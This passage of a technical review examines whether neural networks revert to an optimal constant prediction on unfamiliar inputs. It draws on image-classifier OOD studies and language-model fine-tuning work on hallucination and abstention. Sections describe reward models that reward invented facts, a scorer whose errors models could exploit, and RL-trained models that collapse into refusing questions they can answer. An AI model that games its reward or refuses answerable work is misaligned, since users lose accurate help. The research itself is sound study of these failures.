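Kang and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by limiting inputs to norm 1. Images are also limited, because pixels have a maximum brightness. If the brightest pixel in a photograph is at 80 per cent of the maximum, the pixel values can be scaled up by only a quarter. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, although searching along such directions can in principle still produce confident predictions. Many other inputs, such as sums of money or readings from a broken sensor, have no such limit.

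### Does a bounded output explain the difference?

Rocha and colleagues also treat the two findings as correct in different regimes. They attribute convergence to three things: softmax probabilities can't diverge, normalization layers bound the activations, and in high dimensions a distant input drives the features toward a region where the network outputs little more than its bias. A regression network with few input dimensions and no normalization has none of these properties, so it diverges.

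Softmax is a weak part of this explanation, because a bounded output need not approach the OCS. In the example above, certainty about class B diverges from the OCS by ln 5 = 1.61, the largest possible value. Under the theorem of Hein and colleagues, softmax outputs approach this kind of certainty. Softmax isn't necessary for the drift toward the OCS either, since Kang and colleagues also found it with squared error and Gaussian NLL.

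Normalization is only a partial explanation. Layer normalization bounds the activations, but batch normalization only applies fixed constants at test time, so the network is still affine in each region and the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies. Kang and colleagues also found similar trends in networks with no normalization.

The number of input dimensions matters more than distance because a high-dimensional input can change in many directions that don't affect the network's output. High dimension alone doesn't stop a ReLU network from becoming confident far from the training data, since the theorem holds for any number of inputs. But if a network responds to 10 directions out of 784, an input in a random direction typically keeps only about 11 per cent of its length within them, compared with about 71 per cent if the network responds to one direction out of two. With a single input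 there are no other directions, so moving far enough from the training data can only scale the input up. Real distribution shifts aren't in random directions, which is why adversarial digits can break the pattern despite having 784 inputs.

### Regression with one input

Rocha and colleagues tested a case where turning is impossible. They trained networks with one input and one hidden layer of 64 units to compute x² between −3 and 3, and tested them between −6 and 6. If the training inputs are spread evenly over the interval, the mean label is 3, so the OCS is a constant prediction of 3.

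The ReLU network continues roughly along the tangent at the edge of the training range, 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27, while the correct answer is 36. The OCS is much farther from both values than they are from each other.

A network with sigmoid units, whose activations level off at 0 and 1, did settle on constant predictions, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Rocha and colleagues explain that a different set of hidden units remains active on each side, so the two constants can differ. Neither is close to the OCS of 3, because the features stop changing but don't vanish.

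GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, is linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. Fitting a symmetric function usually takes hidden units with both positive and negative input weights, so some units grow on each side and the network usually diverges in both directions. The trained network had 34 units with positive weights and 30 with negative ones, and its outer slopes were 5.50 and −5.93. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, but the correct value is 40,000.

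Rocha and colleagues repeated this with GELU networks of 4 to 128 units, and 14 of 15 diverged on both sides. In the other, every input weight was positive, so far to the left all the units switched off and the prediction returned to the output bias. Rocha and colleagues count this as the convergence that Kang and colleagues describe. But returning to the bias means returning to the OCS only if claim B holds, and there is no reason to expect that when the target is x². For example, if a ReLU network has only positive input weights, fits the target at x = −3, and has no active units to the left of that point, its bias must be 9, which is three times the OCS.

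Diverging outputs can be correct when the target function is piecewise linear. For example, a ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval that contains zero extrapolates almost perfectly because it extends the correct slopes.

### New classes and modern image models

The clearest evidence against claim A in image classifiers comes from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), which compared feature norms for ImageNet test images with those for NINCO, a set of natural photographs of classes outside ImageNet. Across a range of models, the NINCO photographs often had larger norms. Many of the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has many more classes and may include some of those in NINCO, but the result also held for models without this pretraining.

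Noise and other simple synthetic images tended to have smaller norms in most of the same models. Müller and Hein's explanation is that images such as a plain black square vary little in colour and so cause small activations. Claim A therefore often failed for images full of objects, although it held for images with almost no content. Müller and Hein suggest that earlier reports of small norms relied mostly on simple networks and very long training.

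The small feature norms of synthetic images led detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance to accept some of these images as familiar. Müller and Hein set the detector's threshold to accept 95 per cent of ImageNet test images, then ran 17 tests with synthetic images. They counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10 per cent of the synthetic images. A ConvNeXtV2 model failed 5 of the tests, a SwinV2 transformer failed 10 and a vision transformer with CLIP pretraining failed 14. When they scaled all features to length 1 before applying the detector, every model passed every test.

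They also multiplied the features of unfamiliar photographs in the SwinV2 model by a constant, which changed their norms but not their directions. The detector caught all of the photographs when the features were twice their original length, but accepted all of them as familiar when the features were half that length or zero. If unfamiliar features did collapse to the origin, this detector would therefore miss them.

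The training recipe can change the norms even when the architecture is the same. Müller and Hein plotted norms for four ViT-B/16 vision transformers, and only the model trained with a recipe called augreg had norms that varied little between and within the familiar classes. A second model, augreg2, started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in its fine-tuning, but its norms varied far more. The table compares ViT-B/16 models by the share of NINCO photographs that the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted.

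| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Wrongly accepted, original features | Wrongly accepted, length set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| augreg | 84.5% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| augreg2 | 85.1% | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| Original ViT recipe | 81.8% | 35.6% | 31.6% |
| CLIP pretraining, then fine-tuning | 86.2% | 57.2% | 35.8% |

Discarding the length made detection slightly worse for the augreg model. It helped the other three, and 41 of the 44 models in the study, often by a wide margin. The most extreme case was a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart. Before normalization, its detector accepted 98.3 per cent of NINCO photographs, which is worse than guessing. After normalization, it accepted 59.6 per cent. Contrastive losses usually compare only the directions of features, so they do little to constrain the lengths directly.

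These results show that feature length was an unreliable signal for this particular detector. They don't show that predictions stayed far from the OCS, since a long feature may lie mostly in directions that the head ignores. A detector based on maximum softmax probability gives some evidence on that. With its threshold set in the same way, it accepted 58.9 per cent of NINCO photographs on average over the 44 models. If the predictions for these photographs had reached the OCS, which gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of 0.1 per cent, it would have accepted almost none.

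Kang and colleagues state their hypothesis for familiar classes in unfamiliar forms, whereas NINCO contains new classes, so the findings don't directly refute that hypothesis. They do refute the broader claim that unfamiliar inputs generally have smaller features.

Norms may also rise because a few activations become very large, even when average activation falls. For example, a familiar feature with 100 entries of 1 has norm 10. An unfamiliar one with 99 entries of 0.5 and one entry of 10 has norm 11.2, although its total activation is 40 per cent lower. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called ReAct, which clips the large spikes that unfamiliar inputs often cause.

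*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet with different recipes. It concludes that researchers may have tuned many detectors to the activation patterns of convolutional networks, so these detectors may not transfer well to other architectures. Kang and colleagues measured norms only in convolutional networks, so their layer-by-layer results may not transfer well either.

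### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

Low-rank weights are part of Kang and colleagues' proposed mechanism, but they can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers whose training images all come from one visual domain, such as satellite images or microscope images of tissue. All the training images share the look of their domain, so it carries no information about the class. The loss doesn't reward the network for continuing to respond to that look, and weight decay and other regularization discourage that response.

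They trained ResNet-50 networks on eight such datasets and measured the effective rank of the features, a smooth count of the directions in which they vary. In six datasets the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, although the features had 2,048 entries. It was about 62 times the number of classes for the rock dataset and about 13 times for the waste dataset, both of which contain very varied images within each class.

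Yang and colleagues prove that confidence scores can't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones if the head responds only weakly outside the subspace that separates the classes and the unfamiliar features look like familiar ones inside it. Similarly, in an earlier example, an anomaly in directions that the weights ignore lowered the overlap but left the signal unchanged.

The second condition is the opposite of what Kang and colleagues assume. Their theorem requires unfamiliar features to have almost no component in the directions the network responds to, while the second condition requires that component to look normal. Neither paper derives its assumption from how networks train.

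The measurements partly fit both accounts. Under standard training, the features of unfamiliar inputs had more length outside the class subspace than those of familiar inputs in 38 of 40 train–test splits. This agrees with the falling overlap that Kang and colleagues measured, but it doesn't show whether the component inside the subspace shrank. Detection was still poor, and for some models, detectors accepted more than half of the images from entirely different domains. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, which was highly confident on random noise, may be an early example of the same problem.

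Rich pretraining doesn't prevent the loss of rank. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels on varied images, on a single domain. Its effective rank fell during training, and its errors in detecting out-of-distribution images tended to rise. Before fine-tuning, a detector using its features wrongly accepted only 1.09 per cent of images from other domains, but 81.21 per cent of images from new classes within the same domain.

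They then trained new classifiers to do the usual task and also reproduce the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the classes. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 splits, and the error rates of distance-based detectors on other domains fell by an average of 11 to 13 percentage points. This supports the idea that losing feature directions causes some of the detection errors, but the extra training also gave the classifiers information about other domains, so the higher rank may not explain all of the improvement.

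### Conditions under which the pattern has held and failed

In the failures above, the signal usually stays strong, so what the biases encode hardly matters. Claim B alone fails when the signal vanishes but the biases encode the wrong constant, as in the single-input example, or are absent, as in the language models discussed earlier.

| Setting | A: features shrink | B: biases give the OCS | C: predictions approach the OCS |
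|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits and noisy photographs (Kang and colleagues) | Yes, in later layers | Yes, in the models checked | Yes |
| Blurred faces (Kang and colleagues) | Yes, in the layer plotted | Not tested | Yes |
| Adversarially altered digits (Kang and colleagues) | No, larger at every layer | Not tested | No, farther away |
| Faces with impulse noise (Kang and colleagues) | No, larger in the layer plotted | Not tested | No, farther away |
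| ReLU classifiers, inputs scaled up without limit (Hein and colleagues) | No, the signal outgrows the biases | Makes no difference | No, confidence tends to 1 |
| Regression on x² with one input (Rocha and colleagues) | No, except in one GELU network | Not tested | No, predictions diverge or settle on another constant |
| Photographs of new classes, ImageNet models (Müller and Hein) | Often no | Not tested | Not reached for most photographs |
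| Noise and single-colour images, ImageNet models (Müller and Hein) | Yes, in most models | Not tested | Not measured |
| Training on one visual domain, test images from another (Yang and colleagues) | Longer outside the class subspace, total length not measured | Not tested | No, if the features look familiar inside the class subspace |
| Language models with normalized final features and no biases | No, the length is nearly fixed | No, a zero signal gives every word equal probability | Possible only through the input-dependent signal |

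## Can the default prediction be chosen in advance?

The OCS depends only on the loss and the training labels, so changing either should change what a network predicts on unfamiliar inputs. Changing them is a stronger test of the hypothesis than watching predictions drift, because the experimenter controls the supposed cause. It is also the main practical use of the hypothesis, because it lets practitioners choose a safe default prediction.

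### Rewards that make abstaining the fallback

Kang and colleagues tried this in selective classification, where a model may abstain instead of naming a class. Their reward models predict the reward for each action, which is 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A policy then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

If a fraction p of the training images belongs to a class, naming that class every time earns on average

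p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

With ten equally common classes, the value for naming a class is −3.5, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining, so a policy based on the OCS abstains. A standard classifier keeps naming classes however uncertain it becomes, because abstaining is never the right label in its training data.

They compared three policies on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, with five training runs each.

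| Policy | What the network learns | How the policy decides | Abstention as the shift grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction | The reward of each action | Takes the highest predicted reward | Rises |
| Standard classification | The class | Names the most probable class | Almost never abstains |
| Oracle | The class, with confidence recalibrated on the shifted test images | Abstains below the best confidence threshold | Rises |

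Standard classification, reward prediction and the oracle earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the distribution shift grew, reward prediction did increasingly better than standard classification, and its lead was large compared with the gap between reward prediction and the oracle.

The gap widens partly because a classifier that always answers earns less as its accuracy falls. With accuracy a, it earns 5a − 4 on average, which is 0.5 at 90 per cent accuracy and −1.5 at 50 per cent. Abstaining on everything earns 0, so it also beats the classifier once accuracy falls below 80 per cent. The small gap between reward prediction and the oracle is better evidence that reward prediction abstains on the right images, although that gap would also be small if the oracle abstained on nearly everything.

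The policy can also abstain before its predictions fully revert to the OCS. On a clear, familiar image, the predicted reward for the right class is about 1. If the prediction moves a fraction t of the way to the OCS, this reward becomes 1 − 4.5t, so the policy starts to abstain once t exceeds 0.22 and the reward turns negative.

The comparison lacks an important baseline, a standard classifier that abstains whenever its top probability is below 80 per cent. Naming a class that is right with probability p earns 5p − 4 on average, which is positive only if p is above 80 per cent. With ten balanced classes, the classifier's OCS gives each class 10 per cent, so drift to the OCS would make it abstain as well. The oracle is such a classifier, but it also uses the shifted test data for calibration. The experiment therefore shows that the decision rule needs a cautious option that the OCS selects,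 but not that the network has to predict rewards. Kang and colleagues write that their method is probably not better than the best existing ones, and that they wanted to show how the OCS influences decisions.

Whether the fallback is cautious also depends on the mix of training labels. If 90 per cent of the training images belong to one class, always predicting that class earns 0.5 on average, so the policy falls back on it instead of abstaining. Abstaining becomes the fallback again only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 9. Changing the OCS gives no protection if predictions move away from it, as they did for the adversarially altered digits.

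Where it works, an explicit abstention is easier to notice than the plausible mid-range predictions that Rocha and colleagues worry about.

### Fallbacks in fine-tuned language models

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, applied a similar idea to Llama 2 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. Training such a model starts with pretraining on a broad collection of text and continues with fine-tuning on a narrower set, such as questions with answers.

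In this work, a question is unfamiliar if the pretrained model lacks the knowledge to answer it. The researchers measured this by showing the pretrained model a few solved examples and then the question. They used two sets of questions:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions with four options. A question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70 per cent.
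- TriviaQA has questions with short answers. A question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong.

Their hypothesis starts from the fact that pretraining makes some fine-tuning examples much easier to fit than others. The model can learn the answers to familiar questions from associations it already has. It struggles to learn the answers to unfamiliar ones, but it can still reduce the loss on them with the best single prediction for the whole group:

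P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. The formula is the same as for the OCS, but it covers only the unfamiliar examples.

The two formulas give different predictions in one version of the MMLU experiment. Half of the fine-tuning examples were familiar and half unfamiliar. In the first version, the target letters were evenly spread over A to D in both halves. In the second, the familiar targets were still evenly spread, but the unfamiliar targets were half B and half C. The label marginal is then 12.5 per cent A, 37.5 per cent B, 37.5 per cent C and 12.5 per cent D, while P_unf assigns zero probability to A and D.

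As test questions became more unfamiliar, the predictions of the model trained on the first version approached an even split across the answer letters, while the other model's approached 50 per cent B and 50 per cent C. The researchers plotted the test questions separately by correct letter, and the plots show this drift even when the correct answer was A, where it makes the prediction worse.

The TriviaQA experiment varied which training questions were labeled "I don't know". One model trained on the correct answers to all questions. A second trained on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and correct answers for the rest. A third trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions.

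As test questions became less familiar, the model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers, and the model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions said it more often. The model trained with "I don't know" labels on random questions responded the same way to familiar and unfamiliar questions. If 40 per cent of the training examples had this label, the whole-set formula would predict a fallback of 40 per cent "I don't know" for both models trained with it. P_unf would predict 100 per cent for the model with the labels on unfamiliar questions and 40 per cent for the model with random labels. Both models had the same number of "I don't know" labels, so the control shows that it matters which examples have them.

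However, the model may have learned an ordinary rule that maps an internal sign of unfamiliarity to "I don't know", rather than extrapolating as the networks in the image experiments did. The test questions come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning questions, so its training already included examples of how to respond to questions it can't answer. Outlier Exposure works in much the same way, whereas Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained their networks without any unfamiliar examples.

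### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with PPO, a common algorithm of this kind, under two reward schemes. A right answer earned 2 and a wrong one −3 in both, but abstaining earned −3 in one and 0 in the other. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, answering earns on average

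2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

If abstaining earns −3, answering is better whenever the model has any chance of being right, but if abstaining earns 0, answering is better only when that chance is above 60 per cent. A random guess on a four-option question is right 25 per cent of the time and earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. So on unfamiliar questions, the models increasingly guessed when abstaining earned −3 and increasingly abstained when it earned 0. On familiar questions, both kinds of model favoured the correct answer.

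The incentive to guess is much weaker on TriviaQA than on MMLU. Under the harsher scheme, a blind guess that is right 1 per cent of the time earns −2.95, only 0.05 more than abstaining. The models still learned to guess, so the direction of the incentive mattered even when the incentive was small.

The reward doesn't fully determine the fallback either. If the correct letters are evenly distributed, answering B every time earns as much as guessing at random. The models started from a version fine-tuned to abstain on about half of the MMLU questions and 40 per cent of the TriviaQA questions, so they could already either answer or abstain.

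In the 2025 conference version, Kang, Wallace and colleagues repeated the supervised and reinforcement-learning experiments on TriviaQA with another model, Mistral 7B, and found similar behaviour. They note that their account covers questions that are entirely unfamiliar, while many real questions are partly familiar.

### Conservative reward models for longer texts

An ideal cautious biography is hard to write because it should omit only the facts that the model doesn't know. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by rewarding correct facts and penalizing wrong ones. But checking every generated text is slow and expensive, so researchers train a reward model to predict the score.

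A reward model has its own default prediction on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Wallace and colleagues first showed this on MMLU and TriviaQA, with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. Half of the responses in the familiar training examples were correct. The model's predictions on unfamiliar inputs approached 1 when the responses in the unfamiliar training examples were all correct, and 0 when they were all wrong.

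A reward model that falls back on high scores is dangerous because it rewards the language model for inventing facts that neither model can check. What the researchers call a conservative reward model falls back on low scores, which encourages the language model to leave those facts out.

To build one, they sampled responses from Llama 2 7B, the pretrained model they also fine-tuned into the reward model. Llama 2's responses on unfamiliar subjects contain many false statements, so the unfamiliar examples mostly have low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on responses from GPT-3.5, another language model. These include correct facts that are unfamiliar to Llama 2, so some unfamiliar examples have high scores.

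Both reward models were trained on 10,000 examples scored by FActScore, an automated system that splits a text into facts and checks each one. Each correct fact added 2 to the reward and each wrong one subtracted 3. The standard reward model greatly overestimated the true reward on unfamiliar subjects, but the conservative one did not. The table shows the average share of correct facts in texts written by the resulting language models.

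| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

With these rewards, the average reward per fact is 5p − 3, where p is the share of correct facts, so a model breaks even at 60 per cent. Only the models trained with the conservative reward model exceed that share. They also produced at least as many correct facts as the supervised models and far fewer false ones, so they didn't raise the share just by writing less.

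The comparison is confounded because the conservative reward model trained on responses from Llama 2, whose responses it later scored, while the standard one trained on responses from GPT-3.5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with Llama 2's style. Training another reward model on Llama 2 responses in which the unfamiliar examples are mostly correct could test this. The same automated system also scored the training data and the final texts, so its errors could inflate the scores of models that learned to exploit them.

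### Which examples determine the fallback

These experiments show that the fallback in fine-tuned language models depends on the fine-tuning examples that the model could not fit using its prior knowledge, rather than on all of them, as the original claim would imply. Kang, Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which standard networks lack.

The two claims agree for a network trained from scratch. At the start it can't fit any example, so the group it can't fit is the whole training set, and P_unf is the OCS. This is consistent with the early constant phase that Rubruck and colleagues observed. But the network usually fits nearly all its examples eventually, so the original claim holds only if the early constant also survives the rest of training, for example in the biases.

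The revised fallback is harder to predict than the OCS because computing it requires knowing which examples are unfamiliar to the pretrained model, as well as the labels and the loss. The same fine-tuning data can therefore give different models different fallbacks.

The length of training may matter too. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that examples with new knowledge, once the model eventually learns them, linearly increase its tendency to hallucinate. By then the model has memorized the answers to the unfamiliar examples instead of just guessing, and it may have learned to state facts that it has no basis for.

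Kang, Wallace and colleagues measured only the models' outputs. They didn't measure feature norms or the output at zero signal, so their results support claim C by analogy and don't test claims A and B. The mechanism also can't be the one proposed for image networks, because a Llama model has no biases to produce the default output. It needs a strong signal in a particular direction to produce "I don't know".

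### Newer models, and fallbacks that spread too far

Later work also uses the labelling approach. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples several answers to each question to estimate how well a model knows the answer, scales the strength of training by this estimate, and trains the model to say "I don't know" when a question is outside its knowledge. It reports that the model expresses uncertainty when it lacks knowledge and keeps its accuracy on questions it can answer.

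Reinforcement learning has given less reliable results, because the chosen fallback can spread to questions the model can answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on grade-school mathematics. A right answer earned a reward of 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −λ. Answering with accuracy p earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it is better than abstaining if λ is below p/(1 − p). The model's initial accuracy was 70.1 per cent, which gives a threshold of about 2.3.

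With a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3 per cent of held-out problems in both runs. Some abstention is correct, since answering scores better on average than abstaining only above 90 per cent accuracy. But a model that solves 70 per cent of these problems very probably solves more than 3 per cent of them reliably. In a run with a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above the threshold, the model kept answering. In other tasks, the researchers found that a model's accuracy can improve quickly enough during training to prevent collapse, but they did not run the control that would confirm this for mathematics.

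At the threshold, the best constant action for the whole training set changes from answering to abstaining. A collapsed model therefore takes this constant action on familiar questions as well as unfamiliar ones.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can make a model abstain even on questions it should answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 45 per cent on the other half, answering earns 0.75 on average on the easy questions and −1.75 on the hard ones. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, but answering every question earns −0.5 on average. If the decision to answer depends heavily on a bias that all questions share, training lowers this bias and the model stops answering the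 easy questions too.

A model that rarely answers recovers slowly, because the reward gradient for the decision to answer contains the factor q(1 − q), where q is the probability of answering. This factor falls from 0.25 at q = 0.5 to about 0.01 at q = 0.01. Many training procedures add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but its gradient contains the same factor and also fades. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate adjustable number for each question would not collapse. Their theorems don't cover an ordinary transformer, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model showed the late recovery that the theory predicts.

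Several recent methods start from a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. *TIAR* (2026) calculates that answering then breaks even with abstaining at 50 per cent accuracy. It proposes basing the reward for abstaining on the model's accuracy on each question, from 0 when half of the sampled attempts are correct to 1 when all are wrong. *KARL* (2026) found that the training signal for abstention came mostly from questions where all the sampled responses were either wrong or abstentions. On these questions, abstaining always earns a higher reward than answering. Once every response is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

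Che and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the model answers every question during training and also reports its confidence. Training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence reports. After training, the system abstains when the reported confidence is below a threshold. This is similar to the reward models for image classification, where the network estimates the value of every action and a separate rule determines whether to abstain.

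Rewarding confidence reports doesn't always prevent collapse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained Qwen 3 4B on mathematics problems with several such rewards and used another language model to judge whether each response was an abstention.

| Training reward | Abstention, easy problems | Abstention, hard problems | Abstention, all problems |
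|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.2% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Log loss | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Brier score | 97.5% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Log-1 | 0.45% | 0.67% | 0.55% |

Log loss and the Brier score both reward a model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model can get a perfect score by giving no answer and reporting zero confidence, which probably explains the collapse. Che and colleagues' proposal would rule out that strategy by requiring an answer and rewarding correctness separately.

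Training can also fail to produce the chosen fallback, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes gives. If a model abstains 1 per cent of the time and training samples eight responses per question, only about 8 per cent of questions will have an abstention to reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on medical and mathematics questions. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), that work found that limited exploration was a problem in open-ended tasks. Kang, Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from models that already abstained often.

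Pretraining alone may not produce a cautious fallback either. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a model with 318 million parameters trained on classical Chinese texts. The model used expressions of uncertainty in 8.3 per cent of its responses on familiar topics but only 3.5 per cent on unfamiliar ones, although its perplexity was higher on the latter. Phrases such as "this foolish minister does not know" are often a courtesy in classical Chinese, and the model reproduced them where its training texts used them. When asked to continue a story about a Han dynasty envoy presenting the art of flight, it wrote that the emperor was greatly pleased. The model's predictions for each word may still have become less certain on unfamiliar topics, since sampling from an uncertain distribution over words can produce a confident statement.
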